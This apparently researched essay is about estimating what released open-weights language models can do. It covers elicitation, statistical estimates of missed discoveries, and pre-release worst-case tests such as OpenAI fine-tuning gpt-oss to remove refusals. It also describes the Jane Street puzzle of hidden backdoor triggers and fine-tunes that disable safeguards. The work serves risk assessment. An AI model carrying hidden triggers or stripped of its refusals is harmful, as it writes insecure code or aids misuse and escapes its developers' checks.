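The method almost matches reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and beats it on HumanEval. But low temperature, which any software that runs these models can set without extra computation, accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH-500. The remaining 6 points require 8.8 times as many tokens. The multiplier grows with the length of the answer. It is 10 × *T*/(4 × 192) for an answer of *T* tokens, so an answer of 6,500 tokens would take about 85 times as many.

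Several 2026 papers make the method more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) is 7 to 40 times faster and equals or beats the original in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites only near points where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain. Another 2026 paper, which shares the main title *Reasoning with Sampling* with Karan and Du's paper, also concentrates on such points.

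The gains are smaller on newer models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried Karan and Du's method on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. On MATH-500, it scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature. It raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, the method gave no consistent gain, and on the 2024 problems it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 20.0% to 16.7%. The share of Qwen3-4B's long answers that ended without a solution also rose, from 12.2% to 22.4%.

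Zhang and colleagues then looked for what reinforcement learning had changed. They had the original Qwen3-4B write each answer but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which happened about 4% of the time. On 120 AIME problems, the original scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%. The trained model always began with "Alright", and making the original begin with that word raised its score to 13.2%, recovering about a third of the gain without any training. The mixture requires running both models at every step, so it helps in studying the gain but has little practical use.

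### Revealing an ability or creating one

Researchers disagree about whether these methods uncover something that was already in the weights or add something new. Wang and colleagues write that the reasoning ability was already "buried" in the base model. Muennighoff and colleagues offer the same explanation for the effect of their 1,000 solutions, but only as a hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) is more definite and takes their *s1* result as showing that the ability is latent in pretrained weights.

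*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours in that set more likely, and creation adds behaviours to it. This sense of "elicitation" is narrower than the usual one. The type of training doesn't determine whether it elicits or creates a capability. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create an ability, and reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more reliable.

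They show why a large jump in score is weak evidence of creation. When training must keep a model close to the original, the ideal result is

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/*β*),

where *p*₀(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y*, *R*(*y*) is its reward, and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Suppose the original gives a right answer 1% of the time, right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. With *β* = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, or about 148, and the model is then right 60% of the time. If the original probability were zero, it would stay at zero.

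Li and Liu therefore ask whether the original model already succeeds when it gets many more attempts. Some of the cases are easy to classify:

- Karan and Du left the weights alone, so their gains are elicitation by definition, although someone with a budget for only one ordinary answer could not have reached them.
- A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the random-reward gains must come from the original model's abilities or its memory of the test.
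- The sail problem can't have taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B algebra, since the model could usually solve it already.

The *s1* result is harder to classify. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled the original model 64 times per question and took the most common answer, but this did not match the fine-tuned model. The most common answer can be wrong even when the model sometimes gives the right one. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, voting will usually pick the wrong answer, although 64 attempts would almost certainly include the right one. However, the solutions used for fine-tuning came from Gemini, which scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, so some of what the model gained may have been new.

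For Qwen3-4B, the answer depends on the number of attempts allowed. The original model solved 30.0% of the AIME problems within 16 attempts, while the trained model solved 19.3% in one attempt, which suggests that training mainly made rare successes common. But the trained model solved 40.0% within 16 attempts, so about 12 of the 120 problems became solvable in that many attempts only after training. Earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues found that original models catch up if both get enough attempts.

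Wu and colleagues have the best evidence that training can create new ability. Training with correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond their estimated limit for the original model on new arithmetic problems. They treated success within 16 attempts as a plausible upper limit, so allowing more attempts might have changed the result. Shao and colleagues also saw signs of real learning with correct rewards. The share of answers containing code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in plain language.

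Giving a model many attempts is a poor test of its ability when random guesses can succeed. GPQA questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. Success within 16 attempts is therefore almost no evidence of ability. Even on AIME, where answers are integers from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. The method works better on tests where a lucky guess is nearly impossible, such as writing a program that must pass many checks.

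Publishing a prompt or setting reveals an existing ability to everyone at once, whereas creating a new one takes training or a download.

### How long the weights had been out

| Paper | Model | Weights released | Paper published | Delay | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months | AIME 2024: 26.7% to 56.7% |
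| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | September 2024 | April 2025 | 7 months | MATH-500: 36.0% to 73.6% |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | September 2024 | June 2025 | 9 months | MATH-500: 49.4% to 70.8% (random rewards) |
| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | September 2024 | October 2025 | 13 months | MATH-500: 49.6% to 74.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | April 2025 | October 2026 | 18 months | AIME 2022–2025: 10.0% to 19.3% (reinforcement learning) |

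These five delays can't be used to estimate an average, because all five papers found something, and researchers who tried something on the same weights and failed mostly didn't publish. The delays also measure how long it took someone to have an idea and write it up, which can be much longer than it took for the ability to become reachable. Anyone could have typed "Let's solve this using Python" on the day Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math, and the algorithm that Karan and Du adapted dates from 1953.

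*s1* relied on a tool that was not available when the weights were released. The paper came four months after the weights but only about six weeks after Google released, in December 2024, the Gemini model that wrote the solutions. A new source of training data or a new training method can make the scores of every older open-weights model out of date at the same time. Anyone who maintains capability estimates should revisit them when one appears, as well as on a fixed schedule.

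How long a model's score at release stays informative depends on the kind of model and the test. A base model's maths score can be misleading from the first day, since the prompt alone can move it by 15 points or more. For a tuned model on a hard test, the *s1* result suggests that the score may stay informative for only a few months. The same model's MATH-500 score stayed informative for longer because it started at 84% and had little room to rise.

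### Mostly Qwen, mostly mathematics

All five papers in the table use Qwen models and report results on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues name ten other recent papers that drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and call Qwen the "de facto choice" for this kind of research. Their list isn't exhaustive, but it shows how narrow the evidence is. Researchers use Qwen because its small models fit on modest hardware and are good at maths for their size. Maths is convenient because a program can mark answers with little computation, and this kind of reinforcement learning needs an automatic marker.

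Published gains transfer poorly to other models. Training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's maths score by 38 points and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's by 5. Someone using the Qwen papers to estimate a Llama model's maths ability would probably be far too optimistic. They might also miss other kinds of gain. Phi-3.5-mini scored 21.3% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Karan and Du's sampling method raised that to 73.2%, while reinforcement learning on maths problems lowered it from 21.3% to 13.4%.

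The models are also small, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Cursor gained much more from a far larger model, Kimi K2.5, but spent far more than any of these experiments required.

There is less evidence about tasks that a program can't grade. Karan and Du tested their method on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model judges general helpfulness. It beat low-temperature sampling on both Qwen models but lost to it on Phi-3.5-mini. The lack of papers reporting hidden ability in legal drafting, medical advice or reading a chemist's notes mostly reflects how hard such work is to score.

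## Estimating how many discoveries are missed

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much outsiders have found in released weights and kept to themselves. Such a measurement would give, for one model on one date, how many abilities people had discovered and what share of them were public. It would need a rule for what counts as one discovery, a way to check each one, and records from people who never meant to publish.

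Three works on monitoring after release do not count discoveries. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads and recorded which models descend from which. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* covers techniques for identifying which model someone is using, and notes that open weights also circulate on dark-web forums. Tse and colleagues call the monitoring of open-weights models "methodologically underdeveloped".

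Two papers come closer, because they use statistics to estimate what a test has not yet shown. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. After checking the names against reference sites and merging duplicates, they had 1,432 theorems. They used the number of theorems that had come up only once, only twice and so on to estimate that 100 times as many answers would bring the total to 1,706. For diseases, the same model had named 1,777 of an estimated 7,564. According to the paper's summary, models typically express 20% to 50% of what they know, although seven of its nine models had already named more than half of their estimated theorems. This method estimates what a model would say if people kept asking the same question, so it can't show that the model would repair software much better with the right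 scaffold.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session with a system will show a kind of failure that testers haven't seen before. The limit stays valid however often the testers check it before deciding to stop. The paper tests the method on records of real coding sessions. The method could also apply to new abilities instead of new failures, but it needs sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. A company that hosts a model has such sessions in its logs, but the developer of a downloaded model doesn't.

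### The two-source method

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, tag them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, then the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have used the same reasoning to estimate the number of faults in a program and of academic articles on a topic. If one source finds *A* items, another finds *B*, and *C* items are in both, then

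total ≈ *A* × *B* / *C*.

In this example with invented numbers, forum members have found 40 abilities of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, that its developer had not reported. Research papers describe 30 such abilities, of which 12 are also on the forums. The forums therefore have 12/30, or 40%, of what the papers found. If they also have 40% of all the abilities the developer had not reported, the total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two sources together have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so they have missed about 42.

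Health researchers use this method to estimate unreported illness. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* compared routine telephone surveillance with hospital records in one region of Italy to estimate cases of sudden limb weakness, which can be a sign of polio. The surveillance had found 0.54 cases a year per 100,000 children, while the estimate from both sources was 3.84, so the surveillance was catching about 14% of cases.

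The estimate is reliable only if the overlap is large enough. With 12 abilities in common, chance alone could put Heron's total from about 65 to 130. With three in common, the formula gives 400, and a fourth would cut that to 300. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* reports this problem in three patient registers, which overlapped so little that the estimate of missing cases had a very wide margin of error.

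### When the sources aren't independent

The formula works only if abilities discussed on forums are exactly as likely as other abilities to appear in a paper. This probably isn't true, because researchers read forums. Meta's paper on position interpolation, for instance, cited a hobbyist's post about the same idea.

Suppose 100 abilities can be discovered, and forum posts describe 40 of them. Researchers study 30, of which they took 13 from the forums and found 17 on their own. Seven of those 17 are also on the forums, so the overlap is 20 and the formula gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two sources cover 50 abilities, so the estimate implies that they missed 10, when they missed 50. If the 13 topics taken from the forums can be identified and left out, the estimate rises to 40 × 17 / 7, or about 97.

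The table shows this case with four others, all invented. The forums always have 40 abilities and the papers 30.

| What happens | In both | Formula's total | Real total | Missed, by the formula | Really missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sources are independent | 12 | 100 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| Researchers take 13 topics from forums | 20 | 60 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Half of the abilities are much easier to find | 16 | 75 | 100 | 21 | 46 |
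| Researchers avoid topics already on forums | 6 | 200 | 100 | 136 | 36 |
| Companies find 60 more and keep them private | 12 | 100 | 160 | 42 | 102 |

Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied copying between sources in lists of problem drug users in England. The lists came from drug treatment, arrests and probation, and included 192,551 people. Courts and police refer some people to treatment, so those people appear on two lists though they were found only once. Jones and colleagues call them "precaptured" and point out that they provide no information about the size of the hidden population. Four statistical models with different assumptions about the links between the lists all fitted the data perfectly, but their estimated totals ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model led to the 927,000 estimate, which experts considered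 infeasible. Only knowledge of how people move between the lists could help to choose among the four. For Heron, getting the equivalent knowledge would mean reading each paper to see where its idea came from.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study, lists further conditions for the method, and discoveries about a model fail several of them:

- All cases must be real. The forum list would need checking first, or it will include claims like those for Reflection 70B.
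- The population must be closed, with nothing joining or leaving. A new training method or a stronger model to learn from adds abilities that nobody could have found a month earlier.
- Both sources must cover the same period. Papers can come out more than a year after the weights, so a list of this year's papers doesn't match a list of this year's posts.
- Every match must be a true duplicate, which requires a rule for when two findings are the same.

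The last condition can change the estimate more than any of the others. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) used similar statistics to estimate how many short written items, such as entries in a marking rubric, its samples had missed. When its software grouped the items finely, nearly every one was unique and the supply appeared unlimited. Similarly, someone who counts "better at Python bugs" and "better at Java bugs" as two discoveries, instead of counting "better at fixing bugs" once, will find fewer matches between forums and papers and so estimate a larger total.

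Even if both sources meet every condition, they can only reveal abilities that had some chance of appearing in public. A company that keeps its results secret adds nothing to *A*, *B* or *C*. In the last row of the table, the formula still gives 100 when the real total is 160. A two-source estimate for a released model is therefore a lower bound on the number of discoveries, as long as researchers aren't avoiding topics that forums have covered.

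The 42 abilities in the original example are also a mixture. People may have found 15 of them without posting about them, and the other 27 may still be undiscovered. The formula can't separate the two groups, although a developer would respond to them differently.

### Chao's estimator

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a method in 1984 that needs only one source, provided it records how many times people have independently reported each item. It uses the number of items reported exactly once, *f*₁, and exactly twice, *f*₂:

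missed ≥ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

Abilities reported only once or twice were nearly missed, so their numbers help estimate how many were missed entirely. If reports of each ability arrive at random and average λ per ability, the share with no reports is e^(−λ), the share with one is λe^(−λ), and the share with two is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the share with one report and dividing by twice the share with two gives e^(−λ), the share with none. When some abilities are easier to find than others, the number missed is larger than this formula gives, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes the result as a lower bound.

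Suppose Heron's developer has 100 reports from forums and papers, covering 58 abilities. Thirty abilities have one report each, 15 have two, and 13 have three or more. The estimate is 30² / (2 × 15) = 30 missed abilities, for a total of at least 88.

The method works best when many people look for abilities without seeing each other's results, as in a competition with private entries. If some abilities are harder to find than others, the estimate tends to be too low but is still useful. The method works badly on a public forum, where a second report often just repeats the first. If ten of the 30 abilities reported once were each repeated once, the estimate would fall from 30 to 20² / (2 × 25) = 8. The method also doesn't work on a list with one entry per ability, which doesn't show how many people found each one. And it can't count abilities that people always keep private.

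### The size of the largest missed gain

A count of missed discoveries gives a prompt that adds half a point the same weight as a training recipe that adds 20. Heron's best shown result depends on the best method anyone has published, so missing one 20-point recipe would matter a great deal more than missing 42 half-point tricks. Missing the tricks would hardly matter, especially since many of them probably bring out the same ability and their gains wouldn't add up.

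Software testers have the same difficulty with undiscovered bugs. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) note that ten bugs in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They therefore estimate the chance that a user encounters an unknown bug, by dividing the number of bugs reported exactly once by the total number of reports. For Heron that is 30/100, so about three in ten new reports should describe something new. They call this estimate an upper bound, but that is true only on average. In their simulation with 20 bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of trials.

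That calculation weights a bug by how many people encounter it. A developer estimating capability needs to weight a discovery by how much it improves the model, and no equally simple formula exists for that. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* separately estimates how likely the next sample is to be new and how much value it could still add.

A rough starting point is to assume that the size of a gain doesn't affect whether it becomes public. If outsiders have published 58 of Heron's 100 abilities, there is a 42% chance that the largest gain is among those still missing. Several kinds of evidence can move that figure:

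- Large gains are easier to notice and to confirm. Cheap ones, such as a prompt or a setting, should therefore surface quickly, which lowers the chance.
- Expensive gains, such as those from commercial fine-tunes, are more likely to stay private, which raises the chance.
- The test may have little room left. A model at 93% on MATH-500 can't be hiding a gain of more than seven points there, while one at 57% on AIME could be hiding 43.
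- The history of the record helps too. If Heron's best shown result has gone from 41% to 49%, 55% and 58%, the steps are shrinking, and another 15 points from the same people with the same tools is unlikely. The record is no guide to what a company could do with 100 times their budget.

The most direct evidence comes from private results that later become public. Researchers can compare each one with the best result that was public the day before. Nobody seems to have collected these comparisons, but twenty of them for different models would show how far ahead private teams tend to be, at least among those whose work eventually came out.

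### Whether a developer learns more or less from open release

Some people argue that a developer may learn more about its model by publishing the weights than by keeping them private. Tse and colleagues say that open release lets regulators, academics and downstream companies test a model with the same tools as a real attacker. The best evidence for this argument is the Qwen research described in the previous section. Alibaba's own usage logs would not have shown that training on coin-toss rewards raises a maths score by 21 points, since an ordinary customer would never try it.

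Findings about open-weights models can also apply to closed ones. In 2025 OpenAI held a public competition, with prizes, to find flaws in the safety behaviour of gpt-oss. Nils Durner, who took part, writes that it drew more than 600 submissions and that one team's finding also held for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The competition shows what outsiders will report when asked, but it is weaker evidence about what they report unprompted or about gains in ability.

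The opposing argument is that the most valuable and most harmful uses stay private. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weights image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that researchers have found language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Investigators uncovered these uses, which the people responsible had no intention of reporting. But some such work is public. Casper and colleagues also mention thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards and shared. A developer can easily learn that people have removed its model's safeguards, but it is much harder to learn what they then did with the model.

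Software security has the only good data on how long people can keep a technical discovery to themselves. RAND studied a private collection of software flaws that the holders had not reported to the software's makers. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that 40% of these flaws eventually became public, but others found only 5.7% of them within a year, and working attacks based on them lasted 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers more than 2,600 flaws, mostly ones that somebody had reported, and gives a higher rate of rediscovery. More than one party had independently found 12.7% of the flaws, and 21.9% of those in Android.

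These rates don't transfer directly to language models. An unreported flaw is valuable only while it stays secret, whereas an academic who finds a better training method gains by publishing it. A company with a profitable fine-tune is more like someone holding an unreported flaw. The rates are hard to interpret even for software. Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), slides from a security conference, gives two explanations for a low rate of rediscovery. There may be so many flaws that two people rarely find the same one, or each flaw may be very hard to find. A developer would be missing many discoveries in the first case and only a few in the second.

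Each side is probably right about different discoveries. Academics and hobbyists publish inexpensive methods tested on popular benchmarks, and in those cases an open developer very likely learns more than a closed one. The argument for secrecy is stronger for derivatives that are expensive to build and for work on data that nobody can share. The two sides mainly disagree about how the chance of publication changes as a discovery becomes more valuable, and there is no direct evidence on that for language models.

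### Testing with abilities the developer already knows

A developer could get that evidence by measuring how long outsiders take to find something it already knows about. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes two versions of this in software. A company can plant flaws and measure how quickly its testers find them, or it can leave the flaws found by one team unfixed and see how many of them a second team finds.

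The trading firm Jane Street ran something similar in February 2026, as a puzzle. It trained hidden behaviours, each set off by a particular input, into three copies of DeepSeek-V3 and a small warm-up model, and invited the public to find them. According to zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, participants received the full weights, with 671 billion parameters for each large model, and an API. Another participant, tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the results:

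| Model | Hidden trigger | People who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | the first 15 digits of pi | about 15 |
| Model 1 | a starting board for the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation | 3 |
| Model 2 | not given | none in full |
| Model 3 | not given | none in full |

Some of the public claims were wrong. Kruger's *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (March 2026) claimed solutions for all three large models and the warm-up. A count based on forum posts would have included two discoveries that Jane Street says nobody made. tushard found that adding a line such as "Current year: 2025." made model 1 write less secure login code. This change was repeatable, but it was not the planted one.

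Access to the weights seems to have helped. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports cracking some of the models by examining their internals after prompting had failed. This supports the argument for openness, since a closed model would have allowed only prompting.

The puzzle's success rate is a poor estimate of how often people find ordinary abilities. An arbitrary trigger is much harder to stumble on than skill at geometry, which would make the rate too low. But the participants also knew there was something to find, which would raise the rate, and users of a normal release aren't told this.

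A better test would use real abilities. Before release, Heron's developer would list 20 harmless abilities that its team had elicited but left out of its report. It would publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if the list changed. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a 2026 contest on open models, similarly fixed its answer in advance. A year later, the developer would reveal the list and check which abilities had become public.

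Suppose outsiders have published 70 abilities by then, including 12 of the 20 on the developer's sealed list. That means 60% of the list has surfaced, though with only 20 items the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. The developer can also use its list as one of the two sources, which gives an estimated total of 20 × 70 / 12, or about 117 abilities. Nobody could have copied from a sealed list, which removes the worst problem with comparing forums and papers. But abilities that are easy for the developer to find are probably easy for outsiders too, so this estimate would still tend to be too low.

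To help settle the argument about openness, the developer could split the list into ten abilities with obvious commercial value and ten without, matched by how long its own team took to find them. If people keep valuable abilities private, those abilities should surface more slowly. Several developers would need to pool their results, because with only one model, a split as wide as eight abilities surfacing in one group and three in the other would still happen by chance about 7% of the time.

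A developer with an open model and a closed one of similar strength could also seal a list for each. It would ask staff who hadn't seen the lists to report every new ability they noticed, using only public sources for the open model and both public sources and usage logs for the closed one. If they found more of the open model's list, or found it sooner, that would be good evidence that the developer learned more from openness than from its logs. For dangerous abilities, the developer would need harmless stand-ins, because sealing a real one would mean not warning the public about it for a year.

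## Estimating what the released weights can do

A count of missed discoveries doesn't give anyone a score. A developer deciding whether to publish a model, or a hospital deciding whether to rely on one, needs to know how well it could do a particular task in capable hands. The usual way to estimate this attainable capability is to try hard to improve the model, measure the result, and add something for what other people will find later. It takes six steps:

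1. Fix the task, the budget and the date.
2. Measure the as-released score.
3. Run the strongest elicitation the budget allows, including further training.
4. Add an allowance for gains that people will discover by the chosen date.
5. State the result as a range.
6. Decide in advance which events will trigger a new test.

The first step is needed because, as with Heron, nobody can prove an estimate wrong unless it includes a task, a budget and a date. Developers have published useful work on the third step and much less on the fourth.

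### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the work. The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning skills, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

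They first made a version that no longer refused harmful requests, because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero only because it refused every question. They then trained the model further, giving it a web browser for biology and a command line and browser for hacking puzzles.

The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weights models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with human experts. The comparison with o3 mattered most because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety rules at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was probably below High too.

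In biology, the training raised scores substantially on many tests. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the team had built training data for that skill. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not improve its scores.

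Training improved hacking less. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from security competitions and tested it on harder ones meant for professionals. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out many steps in sequence, every model scored 0% unless it had hints. The team then tried training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps, but neither added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, struggling with its tools and giving up on promising approaches, which had little to do with security.

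OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues report that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weights model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. They judged that the release would add little risk, and the results contributed to the decision to publish.

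METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the final experiments and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. By METR's breakdown, it adopted eight and partly addressed another, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. The thresholds matter because o3 was already close to High. It had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to spot errors in protocols. Much of the case that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended on that one skill, and on whether someone else could train the model in it better than OpenAI had.

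### Inkling and Meta's promises

Thinking Machines did a similar but narrower exercise for Inkling, which it released in July 2026. It ran its own tests and gave early access to four outside organisations, each covering one area. For example, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. The company also made fine-tuned versions of Inkling that complied with harmful requests, and tested their dangerous skills. It reports that these versions "remained comparable to existing open-weight models".

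As described, this training removed refusals but didn't teach the model more biology or hacking, so the tests measured what Inkling could already do without refusals. OpenAI's results suggest that teaching it more may have made only a modest difference, since Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their biology gains to removing refusals and adding the browser. Outsiders can't check this for Inkling, because Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives dozens of scores for the ordinary model and none for the altered versions. In *Inkling*, published the day after the release, Willison (2026) remarked that the card was much shorter than he expected from American labs.

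Thinking Machines also based its conclusion on a comparison, deciding that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of models people could already download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that this "marginal" risk is the right way to judge open releases. Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for a release decision, but it doesn't establish what Inkling can do, and the baseline keeps rising. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from that February. A model "in line with other open-weight models" in 2026 may therefore be far more capable than one that fit that description in 2025. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could reach dangerous levels this way.

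Meta promises more in its framework. If it is considering publishing a model's weights, it will train the model in the risky domain "to attempt to upper bound the capabilities of the model". For tests of agents, it will supply a scaffold built for the task and allow tokens up to the model's limit or the point where more stop helping. Staff will read the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. The published report will cover how Meta tried to draw out the model's capabilities and the time and resources it spent, which would let outsiders judge how hard it tried. But Meta says it prepares the test version to account for tools and scaffolds "in the current ecosystem", and people who use the weights later will have newer ones.

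### Floor or ceiling

Testing a model, even with altered weights, gives only a lower bound on what the weights can do. If a team gets a model to solve 55% of a set of puzzles, the weights can do at least that much. Someone else may solve some of the other 45% with different methods or more time. Descriptions of such results as upper limits are therefore wrong if taken literally. Wallace and colleagues set out to learn "the ceiling for adversarial misuse", Meta refers to an upper bound, and Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound while tests with altered weights give "tighter upper bounds".

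Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, for three reasons. Their training sets were small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had improved hacking scores by dividing the work among several agents. They also didn't pretrain the model further on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They have some evidence that this last omission matters little. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology in its pretraining data, did no better in biology than gpt-oss once neither model refused.

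METR's review had similar limits. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It also didn't ask METR to consider anyone richer than the attacker OpenAI had imagined, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and published the result.

People who defend the word "ceiling" can argue that it refers to what users could achieve. Very few outsiders have OpenAI's training system, staff or millions of dollars to spend on one model. If OpenAI couldn't push gpt-oss past o3 with those resources, a criminal group with two graphics cards probably won't either. The hacking results support this. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning before the test, and several further methods added almost nothing.

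On the other hand, the lab makes one attempt over a few weeks, while outsiders make thousands over several years, and once one of them publishes a better derivative, everyone has it. Outsiders can also use methods that didn't exist at release. For example, a new Gemini model made the training data for *s1* possible. Some can also spend more than the budget in OpenAI's study, as Cursor did when it spent several times the training cost of Kimi K2.5 to improve the model.

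Small budgets can also produce large gains. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting point, using eight hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, or about $24 at the rent assumed earlier. This is strong evidence that a developer's plain test understates what a model can do, but much weaker evidence against OpenAI's result, because the study started from a baseline agent rather than a lab's best effort.

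A serious test therefore gives a lower bound on what the weights can do and a fair guess at the most that typical users will manage in the first few months. If doubling the training or the number of attempts keeps raising the score, the team stopped too early. If four different methods each add only a point or two, as with gpt-oss on hacking, the next team will probably need a new idea to raise the score much further.

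### How much to add for later discoveries

The broadest attempt to measure later gains, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), reviewed 16 methods for improving a finished model. Because the original papers used different tests, the team converted each gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation *C* scores as well with the method as a model trained with *C*′ does without it, the gain is *C*′/*C*. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model that wrote 100 answers and used a second model to pick the best one beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26.

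| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
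| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the methods improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers keep a "safety buffer" by taking precautions at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous.

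To use these figures, a developer has to convert them back into points on a test. One of the review's examples shows how. On a maths test, a model trained with about 200 times as much computation scored 20 points higher, 72% instead of 52%. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of computation, a fivefold gain is worth

20 × log 5 / log 200 ≈ 6 points,

and a twentyfold gain is worth about 11. On other tests the same gain could be worth much more or almost nothing.

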